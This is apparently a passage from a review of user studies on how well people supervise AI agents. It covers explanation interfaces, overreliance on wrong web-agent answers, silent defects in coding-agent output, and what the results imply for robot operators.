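The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a *specification*, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

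People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because a sensible plan can fail at a single step. A flowchart reading "check battery, choose route, deliver parcel" would look equally reasonable whether or not the robot correctly estimated the risk of a fall.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the original log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

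| Measure | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they recognised a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 48 judgements with each interface, and the difference in accuracy comes to two judgements. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the original log and the new interface. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers. Overreliance therefore stayed the same, but people were more confident when they overrelied with the new interface.

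The rise in confidence is a reason for concern, but a study with only 12 participants does not establish it. The standardised effect size was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved included zero. Many participants also redid the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The ticks marked requirements as met according to the agent's own log, so if the log was wrong, the tick was too. A reader who saw both could mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence.

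### Confident supervisors and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 people through six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

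Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
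| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without examining a task-specific risk in this way. Most people did check the code, but in 23 attempts they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five attempts, people produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

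These results resemble an old problem in supervising machines. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that people also monitor reliable automation less closely.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relationship with success, so it did not make up for weaker programming. The study was too short to show whether delegation erodes skill over time, though one person in the preliminary interviews complained of getting rusty.

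Participants' attention may also have faded quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Feedback may have helped. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, participants increased their success rate on silent defects from 28% to 51%, though some of this improvement could come from practice. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks addressed the task's actual requirements. Their confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

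### Help or false reassurance

The argument for explanations is that watching an agent often isn't enough. Nobody could reliably tell from play alone which Space Invaders agent was blind to its own ship, and an operator can't see a 2% risk estimate by looking at a robot. The gains in the fault-finding studies were large, and comparison groups in three of them show that practice alone did not produce those gains.

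The argument against explanations is that they can make people feel they have checked something when they haven't. An explanation may repeat the agent's mistake in a more convincing form, and it takes up attention that people could give to the agent or its surroundings. Poor explanations can also make people perform worse, as when chess players solved fewer puzzles with some saliency maps than with none.

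Good evidence supports both arguments, and the participants' instructions may explain much of the difference. In Olson and colleagues' study, participants knew that one of two agents was flawed. Participants in Singh and colleagues' study had just watched a failure, and those in Khanna and colleagues' study knew that the agent would lose. In the studies of language-model agents, by contrast, people first had to decide whether anything was wrong. Explanations seem better at helping people locate an error they are already looking for than at prompting them to look for one.

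The more successful designs also gave people something definite to do. Olson and colleagues asked participants which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, then showed them a chart of their answers before they made a final decision. In the programming study, people who examined a task-specific risk fixed 26 of 40 defects, compared with 2 of the other 31, though better programmers may have been more likely both to examine the risk and to fix the defect. The search trees contained predictions that people could test against the rules of the game, and the specification stated the agent's assumptions, which some participants used to find errors. Khanna and colleagues added a fixed order of questions.

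Only the review procedure was tested separately in a controlled experiment, so the other features remain promising guesses. They suggest a better message for the delivery robot: "I assume a 2% risk of falling on the ledge. Above 5.7%, the long route is better. Is the ledge icy?" An operator could compare the 2% with the record of past crossings and check a camera for ice. When the message is shown would also matter, because a method such as HIGHLIGHTS could leave out this junction.

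### From volunteers to trained operators

None of these studies tested professional operators supervising a physical robot, and the game studies are the furthest from that job. Games have fixed rules, so a person can be certain that a base never regains health, but a robot's operator has no equally simple rule for how slippery a ledge is. Participants also spent an hour or two with the agents, while an operator might work with the same robot for months and learn how it tends to behave.

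Training could therefore make explanations more useful. The programming results suggest that people who know the work are better at recognising errors, and the developers of the Tug-of-War agent found serious faults they hadn't known about beforehand. Operators may also take more care when mistakes have consequences. One participant in the programming study reported checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

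Operators of a good agent see far fewer failures than participants in these studies did. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks contained a silent defect. If one correct result is enough to make people less vigilant, 50 successful deliveries in a row could have a much larger effect. Operators must also often act before the outcome is known, whereas most of these participants reviewed finished work. Diagnosing failures and supervising an agent can require different abilities, as with the language model that did the first well and the second poorly.

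The results from web and programming agents should apply more easily to office work, because the participants in those studies resemble the office workers who use such tools. An experiment on rare physical failures would have to be large, even if it were realistic. If 12 operators each supervised 50 trips by a robot that fails on 2% of them, they would see about 12 failures altogether, too few to tell whether one explanation led to less overreliance than another.
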